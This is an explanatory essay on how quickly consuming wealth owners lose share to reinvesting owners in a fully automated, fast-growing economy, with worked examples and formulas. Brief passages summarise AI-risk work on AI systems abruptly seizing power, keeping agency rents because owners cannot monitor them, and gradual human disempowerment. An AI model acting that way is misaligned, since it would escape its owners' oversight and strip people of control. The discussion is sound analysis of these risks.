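# How fast owners who consume lose ground to owners who reinvest when growth is explosive

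## Who are the consuming and reinvesting owners, and why would one lose ground to the other?

A fortune grows by what it earns, minus what its owner spends. If two people start with equal fortunes and earn the same return, the one who spends less will end up with the larger share of their combined wealth. Today this effect is less visible because most people live on their wages. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to matter far more in an economy where machines do nearly all the work, since almost all income would then go to the machines' owners. Such an economy might also grow by 10, 30 or even 100 percent a year. It is an open question whether owners who spend would take generations, years or months to lose most of their share of its wealth.

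Here, a *principal* is any person, family, foundation, firm or state that owns wealth and on whose behalf AI systems act. The term comes from the principal–agent problem in economics, in which a principal hands a task to an agent and must get the agent to do what the principal wants, although the agent may have different interests and the principal cannot watch everything. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, by the AI researcher Tom Davidson and a co-author, applies the idea to people who delegate work to AI systems.

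A *consuming principal* regularly spends part of its wealth or income on things that yield no further return, such as food, holidays, medical care or grants to the poor. Examples are a retired couple living off their shares and the typical American charitable foundation, which must by law pay out at least 5 percent of its assets each year (Trammell and Patel, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, 2025). A *reinvesting principal* puts all or nearly all of its return back into productive capital. A family trust that limits how fast heirs can spend the money comes close, as does a company that keeps its profits to build more factories. The labels describe behaviour, so a reinvesting family can become a consuming one if an heir starts spending the money.

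### Two owners with equally good advisers

Suppose two principals, Ada and Ben, each own $100 million. Their AI advisers are equally good and serve them faithfully, without stealing, shirking or pursuing aims of their own. Both fortunes earn a *return* of 30 percent a year, which is what the wealth earns before any spending. (The 30 percent is an assumption for the arithmetic, though Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated world to be many times higher than 5 percent.) Ada reinvests everything, so her fortune grows by 30 percent a year. At the end of each year, Ben spends 5 percent of what he held at the start of the year and reinvests the rest, so his fortune grows by 25 percent a year.

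| Years elapsed | Ada's wealth | Ben's wealth | Ben's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | 50% |
| 1 | $130 million | $125 million | 49% |
| 10 | $1.38 billion | $0.93 billion | 40% |
| 20 | $19.0 billion | $8.7 billion | 31% |
| 30 | $262 billion | $81 billion | 24% |
| 50 | $49.8 trillion | $7.0 trillion | 12% |

The last column gives Ben's *wealth share*, which is one principal's or group's wealth as a fraction of all wealth. Here "all wealth" is what Ada and Ben own. Ben's share fell because he spent more of his wealth than Ada did, not because anyone took anything from him or his adviser made a mistake. A cleverer adviser would not have changed the outcome if Ada had it too, unless it persuaded Ben to spend less. If both had spent 5 percent a year, or both 15 percent, his share would have stayed at one half for as long as they continued.

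Trammell and Patel make the same observation about a whole society. Once AI systems do the investing, they reason, individual investing talent stops mattering, because everyone with a given budget gets the best advice that budget can buy. If people also paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would be very high but would stop rising. They doubt that people would all save the same fraction or earn the same return. Their argument about saving requires only that some people persistently save more than others, whatever the reason.

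### Why wages make today's economy different

Few people today get their income from a fortune, as Ben does. Trammell and Patel put the capital share in developed countries, the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital, at between 20 and 40 percent historically. (Capital is everything productive apart from labour, from a barber's scissors to factory equipment.) The rest has gone mostly to people who work. About a quarter of Americans own no more than they owe, and 42 percent held no stocks as of 2022.

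A nurse who spends her whole salary this year will earn it again next year. Her wage does not depend on how much she saves, so spending everything can leave her without a comfortable retirement but cannot take away most of her income. Wages also let each generation build new wealth, even if earlier generations spent the family fortune, because young workers save part of their pay for old age.

Full automation would remove that floor. The finance economists Bond and Kremens (2024) define automation as using capital instead of labour to perform tasks, and study what follows if every task is eventually automated. *Full automation* here means that machines can produce everything people value, or a close substitute, so labour no longer limits output. Some jobs could remain, since some listeners may still pay for a human violinist, but the owners of machines would receive nearly all income.

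In that state the nurse's income next year is the return on whatever she kept this year, plus whatever the government or a relative gives her. Trammell and Patel conclude that neither a person who splurged a fortune nor their heirs could ever really recover from it. (They also argue that returns would hold up however much capital accumulates, which is a separate and contestable claim.) The quarter of Americans without wealth are not consuming principals on this definition. They start with a share of zero, so the speed at which spenders lose ground directly matters only to people who enter the period owning something.

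### Losing influence without a seizure of power

The concern about how fast a share can shrink comes largely from work on AI risk. Most of that work deals with deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, or with AI systems that turn on people abruptly to gain a decisive advantage. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes another route. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people in part because they needed people. Governments had reason to look after citizens whose work was valuable, and a culture that ruined its members' ability to work tended not to last. Once AI does the work, that dependence weakens. Firms, voters and officials could each hand over a little more to AI for ordinary competitive reasons, and losses in one domain would speed losses in the others. People could end up with very little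 say even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

Davidson answered them in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes that he labels very rough. He agrees that wages would end. But he points out that if AI systems earn nothing, all income is capital income and goes to humans, whose AI systems can invest it for them with superhuman skill, so the human share of wealth need not fall. If AI does what its owners want, he expects power to become concentrated among some people, and he guesses that everybody losing power is ten times less likely than that.

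This reply is about the combined share of human owners, not how it is divided among them. If every AI system obeys its owner and none owns anything, human owners' shares add up to 100 percent, as Ada's and Ben's do in every row of the table. Davidson himself suggests that a state could give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and forbid them to withdraw more than the interest each year. This would secure everyone an income without further redistribution, but it would not secure anyone's share of total wealth, because if someone spends the whole return, their wealth does not grow. Under this rule, if Ben withdrew all his interest, he would spend $30 million a year and still own $100 million after ten years, about 7 percent of his and Ada's combined wealth.

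The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had come close to this point earlier, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Its premise is that a group of humans could gain about as much influence over the long-run future as a similarly sized AI system with alien goals, by using a strategy analogous to the AI's. Saving is one such strategy, but many people would rather not save. Christiano wrote that someone who cares less than average about the long term will have less influence over it, but he considered this a one-time advantage for the other side that doesn't change the basic dynamics. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, thought this too glib, since even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the future's potential value.

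Whether the loss happens only once depends on how people spend. Suppose Ben sets aside $16.7 million at the start, lives forever on the $5 million a year that it earns, and never touches the other $83.3 million or its return. His share slips from 50 percent to a little over 45 and stays there, which is Christiano's one-time loss. In the table, Ben also spends $5 million in the first year, but his spending rises with his fortune, so he loses ground every year.

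Kulveit, replying to Davidson's notes, raised a different objection, that legal ownership may not amount to control. The British tax authority, for example, still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king lost his say over the money long ago. Kulveit added that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Another critic doubted that a good adviser is enough when the law keeps most people out of the leading AI companies. If these objections hold, Ben is worse off than the table suggests. His share falls there even though he is assumed to have secure property, an obedient adviser and access to the same investments as Ada.

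### A falling share of growing wealth

Ben loses ground only in relative terms. He spends about $37 million in the tenth year, up from $5 million in the first, and ends that year with more than nine times his original fortune. His share of the total can shrink towards zero even as his wealth keeps growing.

An owner who consumes may mind losing ground to one who reinvests even if his own wealth grows. In an exchange that appears in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Christiano compared AI to the rise of China, which he thought makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. He thought AI would probably raise people's absolute wealth too, but that people also care about their "fraction of influence over the future". He was mainly discussing AI systems that grow rich on agency rents, the gains an agent can keep because its principal cannot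 monitor it perfectly, but he noted that people could lose ground in the same way to other people who use AI more effectively. If AI is faithful, there are no agency rents and only that second possibility remains. Davidson and his co-author wrote in a footnote that they were not sure why the fraction should matter in addition to the total. Their best guess was that influence is zero-sum and resources are finite.

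The guess looks right for some things and wrong for others. Ben's medical care gets no worse because Ada is richer than he is. But if they both want the world's most beautiful beach, or back opposite sides in a dispute over what the law should be, her spending makes it harder for him to get what he wants, and growth that makes them both richer does not help him. How much a falling share matters to an owner depends on how much of what they want requires competing with other owners.

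### Generations, years or months

In the table, Ben's wealth falls to half of Ada's in almost 18 years, and his share of their combined wealth drops from a half to a quarter in about 30. That is slow for an economy growing at 30 percent a year, but a man who starts at forty would live to see most of the decline. Different assumptions give very different speeds.

Spending is the most obvious reason one owner would lose ground to another. If Ben spent half of his return each year, or 15 percent of his wealth, he would fall to half of Ada's wealth in under six years. Nobody has observed how people handle returns this large, so it is hard to say how much Ben would realistically spend. Even an owner who consumes the entire return, in an economy that doubles every year, takes a full year to fall to half of a reinvesting owner's wealth. Falling that far within months would require still faster growth,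 an owner who spends capital as well as returns, or some cause besides spending.

Unequal returns are one such cause. If Ada earned 60 percent and Ben 30, with Ben still spending his 5, he would have half her wealth in less than three years. Trammell and Patel cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment. If size itself raises the return, then spending not only shrinks the fortune now but also lowers the rate at which the remainder grows later.

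The kind of assets an owner holds may matter as much as how well the owner manages them. Real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy. Even a homeowner who always reinvests could therefore miss most of the growth.

How much ground the consuming owner loses depends on how long the boom lasts. Trammell and Patel explicitly make no claim about how long capital-driven growth would last. If returns of 30 percent continued for ten years, Ben in the table would end up with 40 percent of the joint wealth. After thirty years at that rate, he would have 24 percent.

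## How does a difference in spending turn into a loss of share?

Each year Ada's fortune grows by a factor of 1.30 and Ben's by a factor of 1.25. The *wealth ratio*, which is the consuming side's wealth divided by the reinvesting side's, is therefore multiplied each year by 1.25/1.30, or about 0.96. It starts at 1 and falls to 0.96 after one year and 0.92 after two. A small change in how we state the growth rates turns this multiplication into a subtraction, which makes the speed easier to work out for other owners.

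### Continuous and annual rates

An annual rate compares wealth at the end of a year with wealth at the start, while a *continuous rate* compounds at every instant. For the same growth, the continuous rate is lower because what an owner earns in January is already earning a return by February. The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of 1 plus the annual rate, so wealth that doubles in a year has an annual rate of 100 percent and a continuous rate of ln(2), or 69.3 percent.

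| Annual rate | Continuous rate | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 7.3 years |
| 30% | 26.2% | 2.6 years |
| 100% | 69.3% | 1 year |

The difference between two owners' continuous growth rates gives the rate at which the slower owner loses ground, but the difference between their annual rates does not. If one owner's wealth grows 30 percent in a year and another's grows 25 percent, the ratio of the slower owner's wealth to the faster owner's falls to 1.25/1.30, or 0.962, of its starting value. With growth of 100 and 95 percent, it falls only to 1.95/2.00, or 0.975, although the annual gap is 5 points in both cases. The continuous gaps are 3.9 and 2.5 points. From here on, rates and gaps are continuous unless labeled annual.

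The same conversion applies to spending. Ben spends his $5 million in December, after his fortune has grown by 30 percent. It is 5 percent of what he had in January but only 3.8 percent of the $130 million he holds just before he spends it. An owner who spent steadily through the year would end it as rich as Ben with a *consumption rate* (spending in a year as a fraction of wealth) of 3.9 percent.

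### What cancels and what remains

A principal who earns a return r and has a consumption rate c sees their wealth grow at r − c. After t years it has grown by a factor of e^((r − c) × t), where e is about 2.718. Dividing the consuming side's wealth by the reinvesting side's gives

wealth ratio after t years = starting ratio × e^(−gap × t)

The *growth gap* is the reinvesting side's growth rate minus the consuming side's. It has two parts, the difference in returns and the difference in consumption rates:

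gap = (reinvestor's return − consumer's return) + (consumer's consumption rate − reinvestor's consumption rate)

If one owner earns 30 percent and spends nothing while another earns 20 percent and spends 5 percent of wealth, the first owner's wealth grows 15 points faster, 10 from the higher return and 5 from the lower spending. If both earn the same return, only the difference in spending affects their shares. If two owners start with equal wealth and one spends 4 percent of it a year while the other spends nothing, a return of 5 percent leaves the spender with 1.35 times the original fortune after thirty years. A return of 69.3 percent leaves the spender with more than 300 million times the original fortune. In both cases the spender's share of their joint wealth falls from half to 23 percent.

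A flat tax on all wealth also leaves owners' relative wealth unchanged, as does a crash that takes a third of everyone's fortune. The 5 percent payout rule for American foundations does change it. A foundation that spends 5 percent of its current assets a year grows 5 percentage points a year more slowly than a trust that spends nothing, whatever return they both earn, so its wealth relative to the trust halves about every fourteen years. It gains only on owners who spend more than it does. Trammell and Patel expect the rule to become close to meaningless at the interest rates they foresee, but that is true only of the foundation's own growth, which the payout would barely slow.

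The common return still cancels when it depends on the owners' own saving, rather than being set from outside as it was for Ada and Ben. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys models in which traders set the returns by bidding against one another. In its leading example, the world can turn out one of two ways each period, and traders buy securities that each pay off in only one of the two states. Every trader consumes a fixed fraction of wealth and invests the rest. The return on a security depends on its price, which depends on how much everyone has put into it. But all traders face the same prices, so the prices cancel when we divide one trader's wealth by another's. The ratio is therefore the same whether the common return is high or low, even if the traders' own saving pushed the return down.

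In their more general model, only each trader's saving rate and the accuracy of each trader's beliefs remain after the division. Blume and Easley combine the two in a survival index, and a trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes. The index measures errors of belief and spending in the same units. Suppose an event has a true probability of 50 percent and a trader believes it is 60. In the model, that error lowers the trader's growth by about 2.0 percentage points a period, roughly as much as spending another 2 percent of wealth would. A trader with this false belief who consumes 1 percent of wealth a period will therefore outlast one who judges the odds perfectly and consumes 5 percent. When advisers are as evenly matched as Ada's and Ben's, beliefs cancel too, which leaves only the difference in saving.

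Owners can lose share even when they save the amount that is best for them. Blume and Easley describe markets with too few kinds of securities, in which over-optimistic buyers push asset prices so high that clear-sighted traders sensibly consume more now, invest less, and lose ground as a result. Blume and Easley's strongest results assume an economy of bounded size. When total resources keep growing, people with different tastes may change their spending by different amounts, so the gap in spending can itself depend on growth.

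### From a ratio to a share

A ratio of 1 means that the consuming side owns half of everything. A ratio of 1/9 means it owns a tenth, and 1/99 a hundredth. In general the consuming side's share, s, is the ratio divided by one plus the ratio. The share changes each year by

s′ = −gap × s × (1 − s)

A group's share of wealth shrinks at a percentage rate equal to the whole economy's growth rate minus the group's own. The economy's growth rate is the average of the two sides' rates, weighted by wealth. If the consuming side owns a share s, its growth rate is therefore below the average by gap × (1 − s), where the gap is the difference between the two sides' growth rates. Multiplying this by s gives the equation.

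With a gap of 4 points, a consuming side that owns 99 percent of all wealth loses only about 0.04 percentage points of share in a year, because the reinvesting side owns too little for its faster growth to change the shares much. At 50 percent, the consuming side loses a full point a year, its fastest rate of loss. At 1 percent it again loses about 0.04 points, because it has little left to lose. Over time, its share follows an S-shaped curve, flat at the top, steep in the middle and flat again near zero. Biologists use the same equation for a gene variant whose carriers have slightly fewer offspring than everyone else.

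The consuming side's share can start out nearly flat for decades. At a 4-point gap, it takes 60 years to fall from 99 to 90 percent, and 55 more to reach one half. Measurements from only the first few decades would show almost no change in who owns what, although the ratio of the consuming side's wealth to the reinvesting side's would be falling by a steady 4 percent a year.

### How long the loss takes

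The share moves along a curve, but one way of measuring it moves in a straight line. The *logit* of a share is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(s / (1 − s)). With two sides, the odds are simply the wealth ratio, so the logit falls by exactly the gap every year. The logit of 50 percent is 0. For 90 percent it is 2.2 and for 10 percent −2.2, and for 99 and 1 percent it is 4.6 and −4.6. The time to go from a starting share s0 to a lower share s1 is

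time = [logit(s0) − logit(s1)] / gap

A fall in share from 50 to 10 percent lowers the logit by 2.2. At 4 percentage points a year, that takes 2.2/0.04 = 55 years.

| Gap (points a year) | Wealth ratio halves every | From 50% to 10% | From 50% to 1% | From 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 years | 220 years | 460 years | 440 years |
| 4 | 17 years | 55 years | 115 years | 110 years |
| 15 | 4.6 years | 15 years | 31 years | 29 years |
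| 50 | 1.4 years | 4.4 years | 9.2 years | 8.8 years |
| 440 | 8 weeks | 0.5 years | 1 year | 1 year |

Two foundations with the same investments have a gap of 1 point if one spends 6 percent of its assets a year and the other spends 5. Ben's gap with Ada is 3.9 points, so the 4-point row describes it almost exactly. A gap of 15 points requires either very heavy spending or, as in the earlier example, moderate spending and a worse return. In an economy that doubles every year, an owner with a gap of 50 points would be spending nearly three quarters of the return.

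At 440 points, the reinvesting side's wealth relative to the consuming side's doubles about every two months and grows 81-fold in a year. An owner who spends only the return could fall behind that fast only if the return were at least 440 percent, so the bottom row mostly describes a different situation, in which only one side has access to machines that copy themselves within weeks.

The time a shift in share takes is inversely proportional to the gap, so a small error in estimating a small gap can move the answer by centuries. The sign of the gap determines who wins in the end, but not whether the change is noticeable within a lifetime. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) modelled investors who disagree about how fast the economy grows on average. If their preferences are the same, those with wrong beliefs cannot survive in the limit, but the paper's calibrations found the process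 "excessively slow". Blume and Easley's example suggests why. A trader who thinks a fair coin lands heads 52 percent of the time loses only 0.08 points a period to one who knows it is fair, and would need over 2,700 periods to fall from half of the market to a tenth.

One-off losses can be measured the same way. Losing half a fortune lowers the logit by 0.69, the same drop that a 4-point gap causes in 17 years. If Ben sets aside his $16.7 million once and never spends any of the rest, his logit drops as much as it would in four and a half years of that gap.

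### The 4-point case year by year

The consuming side starts with as much as the reinvesting side in the middle column below, and with nine times as much in the right-hand column.

| Year | Share, starting from 50% | Share, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 49.0% | 89.6% |
| 2 | 48.0% | 89.3% |
| 3 | 47.0% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 46.0% | 88.5% |
| 5 | 45.0% | 88.1% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 85.8% |
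| 20 | 31.0% | 80.2% |
| 30 | 23.1% | 73.1% |
| 40 | 16.8% | 64.5% |
| 50 | 11.9% | 54.9% |
| 60 | 8.3% | 44.9% |
| 80 | 3.9% | 26.8% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 14.2% |

The side that starts at half loses almost exactly one percentage point a year for the first five years. After fifty years it has only 12 percent left and is losing less than half a point a year. The side that starts at 90 percent loses less than 2 points in its first five years. It reaches 50 percent in year 55, and from then on its share follows the same path as the middle column, 55 years later.

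The head start delays the loss of share by those 55 years but doesn't prevent it. Owning nine times as much as the other side adds 2.2 to the logit, and the gap lowers the logit at its usual rate. At 15 points a year the same head start lasts 15 years, and at 440 points it lasts six months.

### Luck, and groups whose members differ

In practice, returns fluctuate. If both sides hold the same investments, the fluctuations cancel. If they hold different ones, the relevant return is the average of the logarithm of each year's growth factor, which can differ a lot from the ordinary average. For example, an investment that is equally likely to gain 80 percent or lose 50 percent each year has an average annual return of plus 15 percent, but one good year and one bad year together leave the owner with 90 percent of the original money. Blume and Easley point out that we therefore cannot tell from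 expected returns alone who will survive. Trammell and Patel draw a related conclusion about the Kelly rule, which is to invest so as to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Among people who save equally and can buy the same investments, those who stay close to the rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything, given enough time.

Luck can hide a gap for a long time. Suppose Ben and Ada start with equal fortunes and Ben's grows 4 points a year more slowly. Assume also that their different investments make the ratio between their fortunes swing by about 20 percent in a typical year. Ben still has a 26 percent chance of being richer after ten years, about 8 percent after fifty and about 2 percent after a hundred. The effect of the gap grows in proportion to time, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of time. The gap eventually outweighs luck, but at 4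 points a year that takes longer than most careers.

The formula also assumes that everyone on the consuming side spends at the same rate. If their rates differ, it overstates how fast the group loses share. If half of the group's wealth belongs to people who spend 2 percent a year and half to people who spend 6 percent, the average is 4 percent, and at first the group loses share at the rate in the table's 4-point row. But the thriftier members' share of the group's wealth rises to 88 percent after fifty years, which brings the group's average consumption rate down to about 2.5 percent. The group therefore takes 77 years to fall from half of all wealth to a tenth, rather than 55. The heaviest spenders lose share much faster than the table shows, and they lose ground to thriftier people on their own side as well as to the owners who reinvest.

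### Growth speeds up as ownership shifts

The same thing happens in the whole economy as inside the group. Total wealth grows at the reinvesting side's rate minus gap × s, so total growth rises towards that rate as the consuming side's share, s, falls. With a 4-point gap the effect is slight. If both sides earn 30 percent a year, total wealth grows by 27.4 percent a year when the consuming side owns half of it, and by 29.5 percent when it owns a tenth.

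A wide gap in spending has a large effect. Suppose capital can double every year, and owners who spend their entire return hold 90 percent of it, while the other owners reinvest everything. The spenders' wealth stays constant, so total wealth at first grows at an annual rate of only 7 percent. That rate passes 30 percent after about two and a half years, when the spenders still hold 62 percent of the wealth. A little over six years from the start, they hold 10 percent, and total wealth is growing at an annual rate of 87 percent. Growth speeds up only because a rising share of wealth belongs to owners who reinvest. The example assumes no new inventions and a return that stays the same however much capital accumulates.

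## Does faster growth make the loss faster?

Suppose Ben has $1 million this time, earns 5 percent and spends $25,000 in a year. His spending that year is consistent with a habit of spending 2.5 percent of his wealth, half of his income, or a fixed $25,000. Now suppose the return rises to 100 percent. If his habit is to spend 2.5 percent of his wealth, he still starts at $25,000 a year, but after five years he is spending more than $3 million a year. If his habit is to spend half of his income, he starts at $500,000 a year. If his habit is to spend a fixed $25,000, he still spends that amount when his fortune passes $100 million.

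In the previous section, the return dropped out of the wealth ratio because each owner's consumption rate was fixed. The return stays in the ratio if the consumption rate changes with it, so whether faster growth speeds up Ben's loss depends on which of the three habits he keeps.

Ada again reinvests everything, and she too starts with $1 million. The returns are continuous rates of 10, 30 and 100 percent. At those rates her wealth doubles every 6.9 years, every 2.3 years and every 8.3 months. (The equivalent annual rates are 10.5, 35 and 172 percent.)

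### Spending a fraction of wealth

If Ben spends 4 percent of his wealth a year, it grows 4 percentage points a year more slowly than Ada's, so it halves relative to hers every 17 years at any return. By the time Ben's wealth has halved relative to hers, Ada's fortune has grown almost sixfold at a 10 percent return, 181-fold at 30 percent, and about 34-million-fold at 100 percent.

Spending a fixed fraction of wealth every period can be rational. It is the best plan for traders in Blume and Easley's leading example, who get the same extra satisfaction from each doubling of their consumption. A higher return gives these traders a reason to save more, because each dollar saved buys more later, and a reason to save less, because they will be richer anyway. With these tastes the two effects cancel exactly, so the fraction they spend does not depend on the return.

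With other tastes, they need not cancel. *Optimal Savings with Preference for Wealth* (2025) points out that very rich people also save a constant fraction of their income in a wider family of standard models, but adds that saving rates seem to rise with wealth in the data. Even if an owner's saving rate stays constant as they get richer, it may still change when the return does.

### Spending a fraction of income

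Now suppose Ben spends half of his income and reinvests the other half. His wealth grows at half the return, which is 5, 15 or 50 percentage points slower than Ada's. The ratio of his wealth to Ada's halves every 13.9 years at a return of 10 percent, every 4.6 years at 30 percent and every 1.4 years at 100 percent. In this case, faster growth makes the loss faster in exact proportion. After ten years at 100 percent, Ben has $148 million and Ada has $22 billion.

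Economists have used this kind of rule since the 1950s, when Nicholas Kaldor proposed that people save different fractions of their wages and their profits. Luigi Pasinetti later extended the idea to workers who save and so own capital. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) applies separate saving rates to an economy that is automating. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), people spend a large part of their labour income and a small part of their capital income, plus a little extra when their shares are worth more. Growth in its model is bounded rather than explosive, so the paper does not test the rule at extreme returns.

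When an owner has both habits, the gaps add up. If Ben spends 2 percent of his wealth plus a tenth of his income, the gap is 3 points at a return of 10 percent, 5 points at 30 percent and 12 points at 100 percent. Most of his spending comes from the wealth part at a 10 percent return and from the income part at 100 percent. Even a small habit of spending out of income accounts for most of the gap if returns are high enough.

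Faster growth can also change which owner gains on the other. Suppose Ben goes back to spending 4 percent of his wealth a year, and a third owner, Cleo, spends a fifth of her income. At a return of 10 percent, Cleo spends only 2 percent of her wealth a year, so she gains on Ben. At 20 percent, she also spends 4 percent, and they stay level. At 100 percent, she spends 20 percent. If they start with equal wealth, at that return Ben is twice as rich as Cleo in a little over four years.

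Blume and Easley find a similar reversal among traders who plan their spending rationally. When total resources keep growing, survival depends on how quickly each trader's benefit from extra consumption declines, as well as on patience and accurate beliefs. A trader whose benefit declines quickly sees little point in saving for a richer future, and so spends more now. If growth is fast enough, this trader can lose nearly everything to a less patient rival whose benefit declines more slowly.

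Ben's position also looks different when we compare him with the whole economy instead of with Ada. In *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (2016), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Piketty worked out how much a family must save to keep pace with the economy. If capital earns r and the economy grows at g, the family must reinvest a fraction g/r of its capital income and can spend the rest. With a return of 5 percent and growth of 1 percent, that fraction is only 20 percent. An owner who spends half of his income today can therefore have a rising share of total wealth, since his own wealth grows by 2.5 percent a year.

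That comfortable margin comes from the gap between r and g. If machines make everything and growth comes from reinvested returns, total wealth grows at nearly the full rate of return once people like Ada own most of it. With a return of 30 percent and growth of 27 percent, a family must reinvest 90 percent of its income to keep pace. If it still spends half, its wealth grows at only 15 percent.

Trammell and Patel use a related calculation to show how quickly investment could leave a country that raises its tax on capital. Their investor starts with equal amounts in two countries and then puts all new investment in the lower-tax one. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. At 100 percent, this takes a year. The capital left in the high-tax country stops growing, just as Ben's would if he spent his whole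 return.

### Spending a fixed amount

The result changes again if Ben spends $50,000 every year, however rich he becomes. With W for his wealth and C for his yearly spending, his wealth changes at a rate of r × W − C. It helps to imagine that he keeps his money in two pots. One holds C/r, which earns exactly C a year. That pays for all his spending, so this pot never grows or shrinks. The other holds the remainder of his starting wealth W0, and he never takes anything out of it, so it grows just as fast as Ada's fortune. Adding the two pots gives

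W(t) = (W0 − C/r) × e^(r × t) + C/r

At a return of 10 percent, Ben needs $500,000 in the pot that pays for his spending. At 30 percent he needs about $167,000, and at 100 percent only $50,000. The other pot grows until the spending pot is negligible by comparison, so Ben ends up with 50, 83 or 95 percent of the wealth that full reinvestment would have given him. His share of the wealth he and Ada own together falls from a half to 33, 45 or 49 percent, and then stops falling.

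Whatever the return, Ben's fortune at first grows 5 percentage points a year more slowly than that of an owner who reinvests everything, because the $50,000 he spends each year is 5 percent of his $1 million. As his fortune grows, the $50,000 becomes a smaller share of it and the gap in growth rates shrinks. The gap falls to 2.5 points after eleven years at a return of 10 percent, after two years and eight months at 30 percent, and after less than nine months at 100 percent.

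Slow growth hurts this owner. At a return of 5 percent, his wealth stays at $1 million while Ada's keeps doubling. At 4 percent, he spends more than he earns and runs out of money after 40 years. A retiree who follows the 4 percent rule is in a similar position, because the rule is to withdraw 4 percent of the *starting* sum in the first year and then raise that amount only with inflation.

Ben is unlikely to keep spending only $50,000 a year in a boom. After ten years at a return of 100 percent he would own about $21 billion, and spending so little would effectively make him an owner who reinvests. He might have run out of things he wants to buy, but he would keep his share only if he reinvested the leftover income. In an interview with Patel, Trammell similarly distinguished people who come to feel they have enough capital from people who never do. He expects the second group to save more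 and, in the long run, to own most of the wealth.

A more realistic assumption is that spending rises over time. If Ben's spending starts at C and grows at a rate g below the return r, the spending pot must start at C/(r − g), because it now has to grow along with his spending. The other pot still grows like Ada's. If his spending starts at $50,000 and rises by 3 percent a year, then at a return of 10 percent Ben ends up with 29 percent of what he would have had by reinvesting everything. That share is 81 percent at a return of 30 percent and 95 percent at a return of 100 percent. Even if his spending rises half as fast as Ada's wealth, he keeps 67 percent at a return of 30 percent and 90 percent at a return of 100 percent.

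At a return of 10 percent, that last habit would shrink Ben's share toward zero. The spending pot would need $50,000 divided by 0.05, which is his entire million, so nothing would be left for the other pot. He would spend half of his income every year, and his wealth would halve relative to Ada's every 13.9 years, as before. His loss is limited only if the return exceeds the growth rate of his spending by more than 5 percentage points, which matches the 5 percent of his wealth that he spends at the start.

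Finally, suppose Ben's spending grows as fast as Ada's wealth. His wealth as a share of hers then falls each year by 5 percent of its starting value, and after 20 years he has nothing. This is true at every rate of return, so faster growth doesn't protect him. Such spending can make sense if it goes toward something rich people compete over, like the beach or the legal dispute in the first section. If the price of the beach rises with the wealth of the people bidding for it, Ben's spending must grow as fast as Ada's wealth just for him to keep renting the same stretch.

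### Counting in doublings instead of years

In the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano suggests measuring history in doublings of the world economy instead of calendar years. By the estimates he used, one doubling took a thousand years and ended around the year 1000, another took a century and ended in 1860, and another took fifteen years and ended in 1975. We can measure time for Ada and Ben in the same way, counting each doubling of Ada's wealth as one unit.

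If Ada's wealth has multiplied by G, then e^(r × t) equals G. The wealth of an owner who saves a fraction q of income has multiplied by e^(q × r × t), which is G^q. When Ada's wealth has grown a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings, an owner who saves half his income has multiplied his wealth by the square root of 1,000, or about 32. Ada is then 32 times as rich as he is. An owner who saves 90 percent has multiplied his wealth by 501, so he is half as rich as she is.

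The formula G^q does not include the rate of return, so thousandfold growth produces the same 32-fold loss whether it takes 69 years at 10 percent or 7 years at 100 percent. The loss is also the same if growth speeds up along the way, as long as the saving rate stays constant.

The table shows all three habits on both clocks. Ben and Ada start with equal wealth, and the last column gives Ben's as a percentage of Ada's once hers has grown a thousandfold.

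| Ben's yearly spending | Return | Ratio halves every | Lost in Ada's first doubling | Left after 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of wealth | 10% | 17 years | 24% | 6% |
| 4% of wealth | 30% | 17 years | 9% | 40% |
| 4% of wealth | 100% | 17 years | 3% | 76% |
| Half of income | 10% | 13.9 years | 29% | 3% |
| Half of income | 30% | 4.6 years | 29% | 3% |
| Half of income | 100% | 1.4 years | 29% | 3% |
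| $50,000 | 10% | never | 25% | 50% |
| $50,000 | 30% | never | 8% | 83% |
| $50,000 | 100% | never | 3% | 95% |

If growth is ten times faster, an owner who spends 4 percent of wealth loses ground at the same rate per year, while an owner who spends half of income loses ground ten times as fast. Measured per doubling, faster growth makes spending 4 percent of wealth nearly harmless and makes no difference to the owner who spends half of income. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether a boom is dangerous for consuming owners, if one measures the loss per year and the other per doubling.

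At a return of 100 percent, an American foundation that follows the 5 percent payout rule loses only about 3 percent relative to a trust that spends nothing, for each doubling of the trust. Trammell and Patel's dismissal of the rule looks reasonable when the loss is measured per doubling, but the trust doubles twenty times in 14 years, and by then the foundation has fallen to half the trust's size.

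Years are the right unit for questions about human lives or institutions, such as how long an heir has to notice the problem or a parliament has to change a tax. Doublings are the better unit if growth will stop at some level of wealth, because the number of doublings left then limits the total loss. If Ada's wealth can only grow another thousandfold, the last column of the table shows the final outcome, and an owner who spends 4 percent of his wealth a year ends up much better off if the growth happens quickly, because he has fewer years in which to spend.

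Trammell and Patel suggest that a minimum spending rate for individuals, like the one for foundations, could stop heavy savers from outgrowing everyone else. The effect would depend on whether the minimum is a share of wealth or of income. At a return of 100 percent, a minimum of 5 percent of wealth would make Ada spend that much, while an owner who spends half of his income spends 50 percent of his wealth. The gap between their growth rates would shrink only from 50 percentage points to 45. A minimum of half of income would close the gap at any return.

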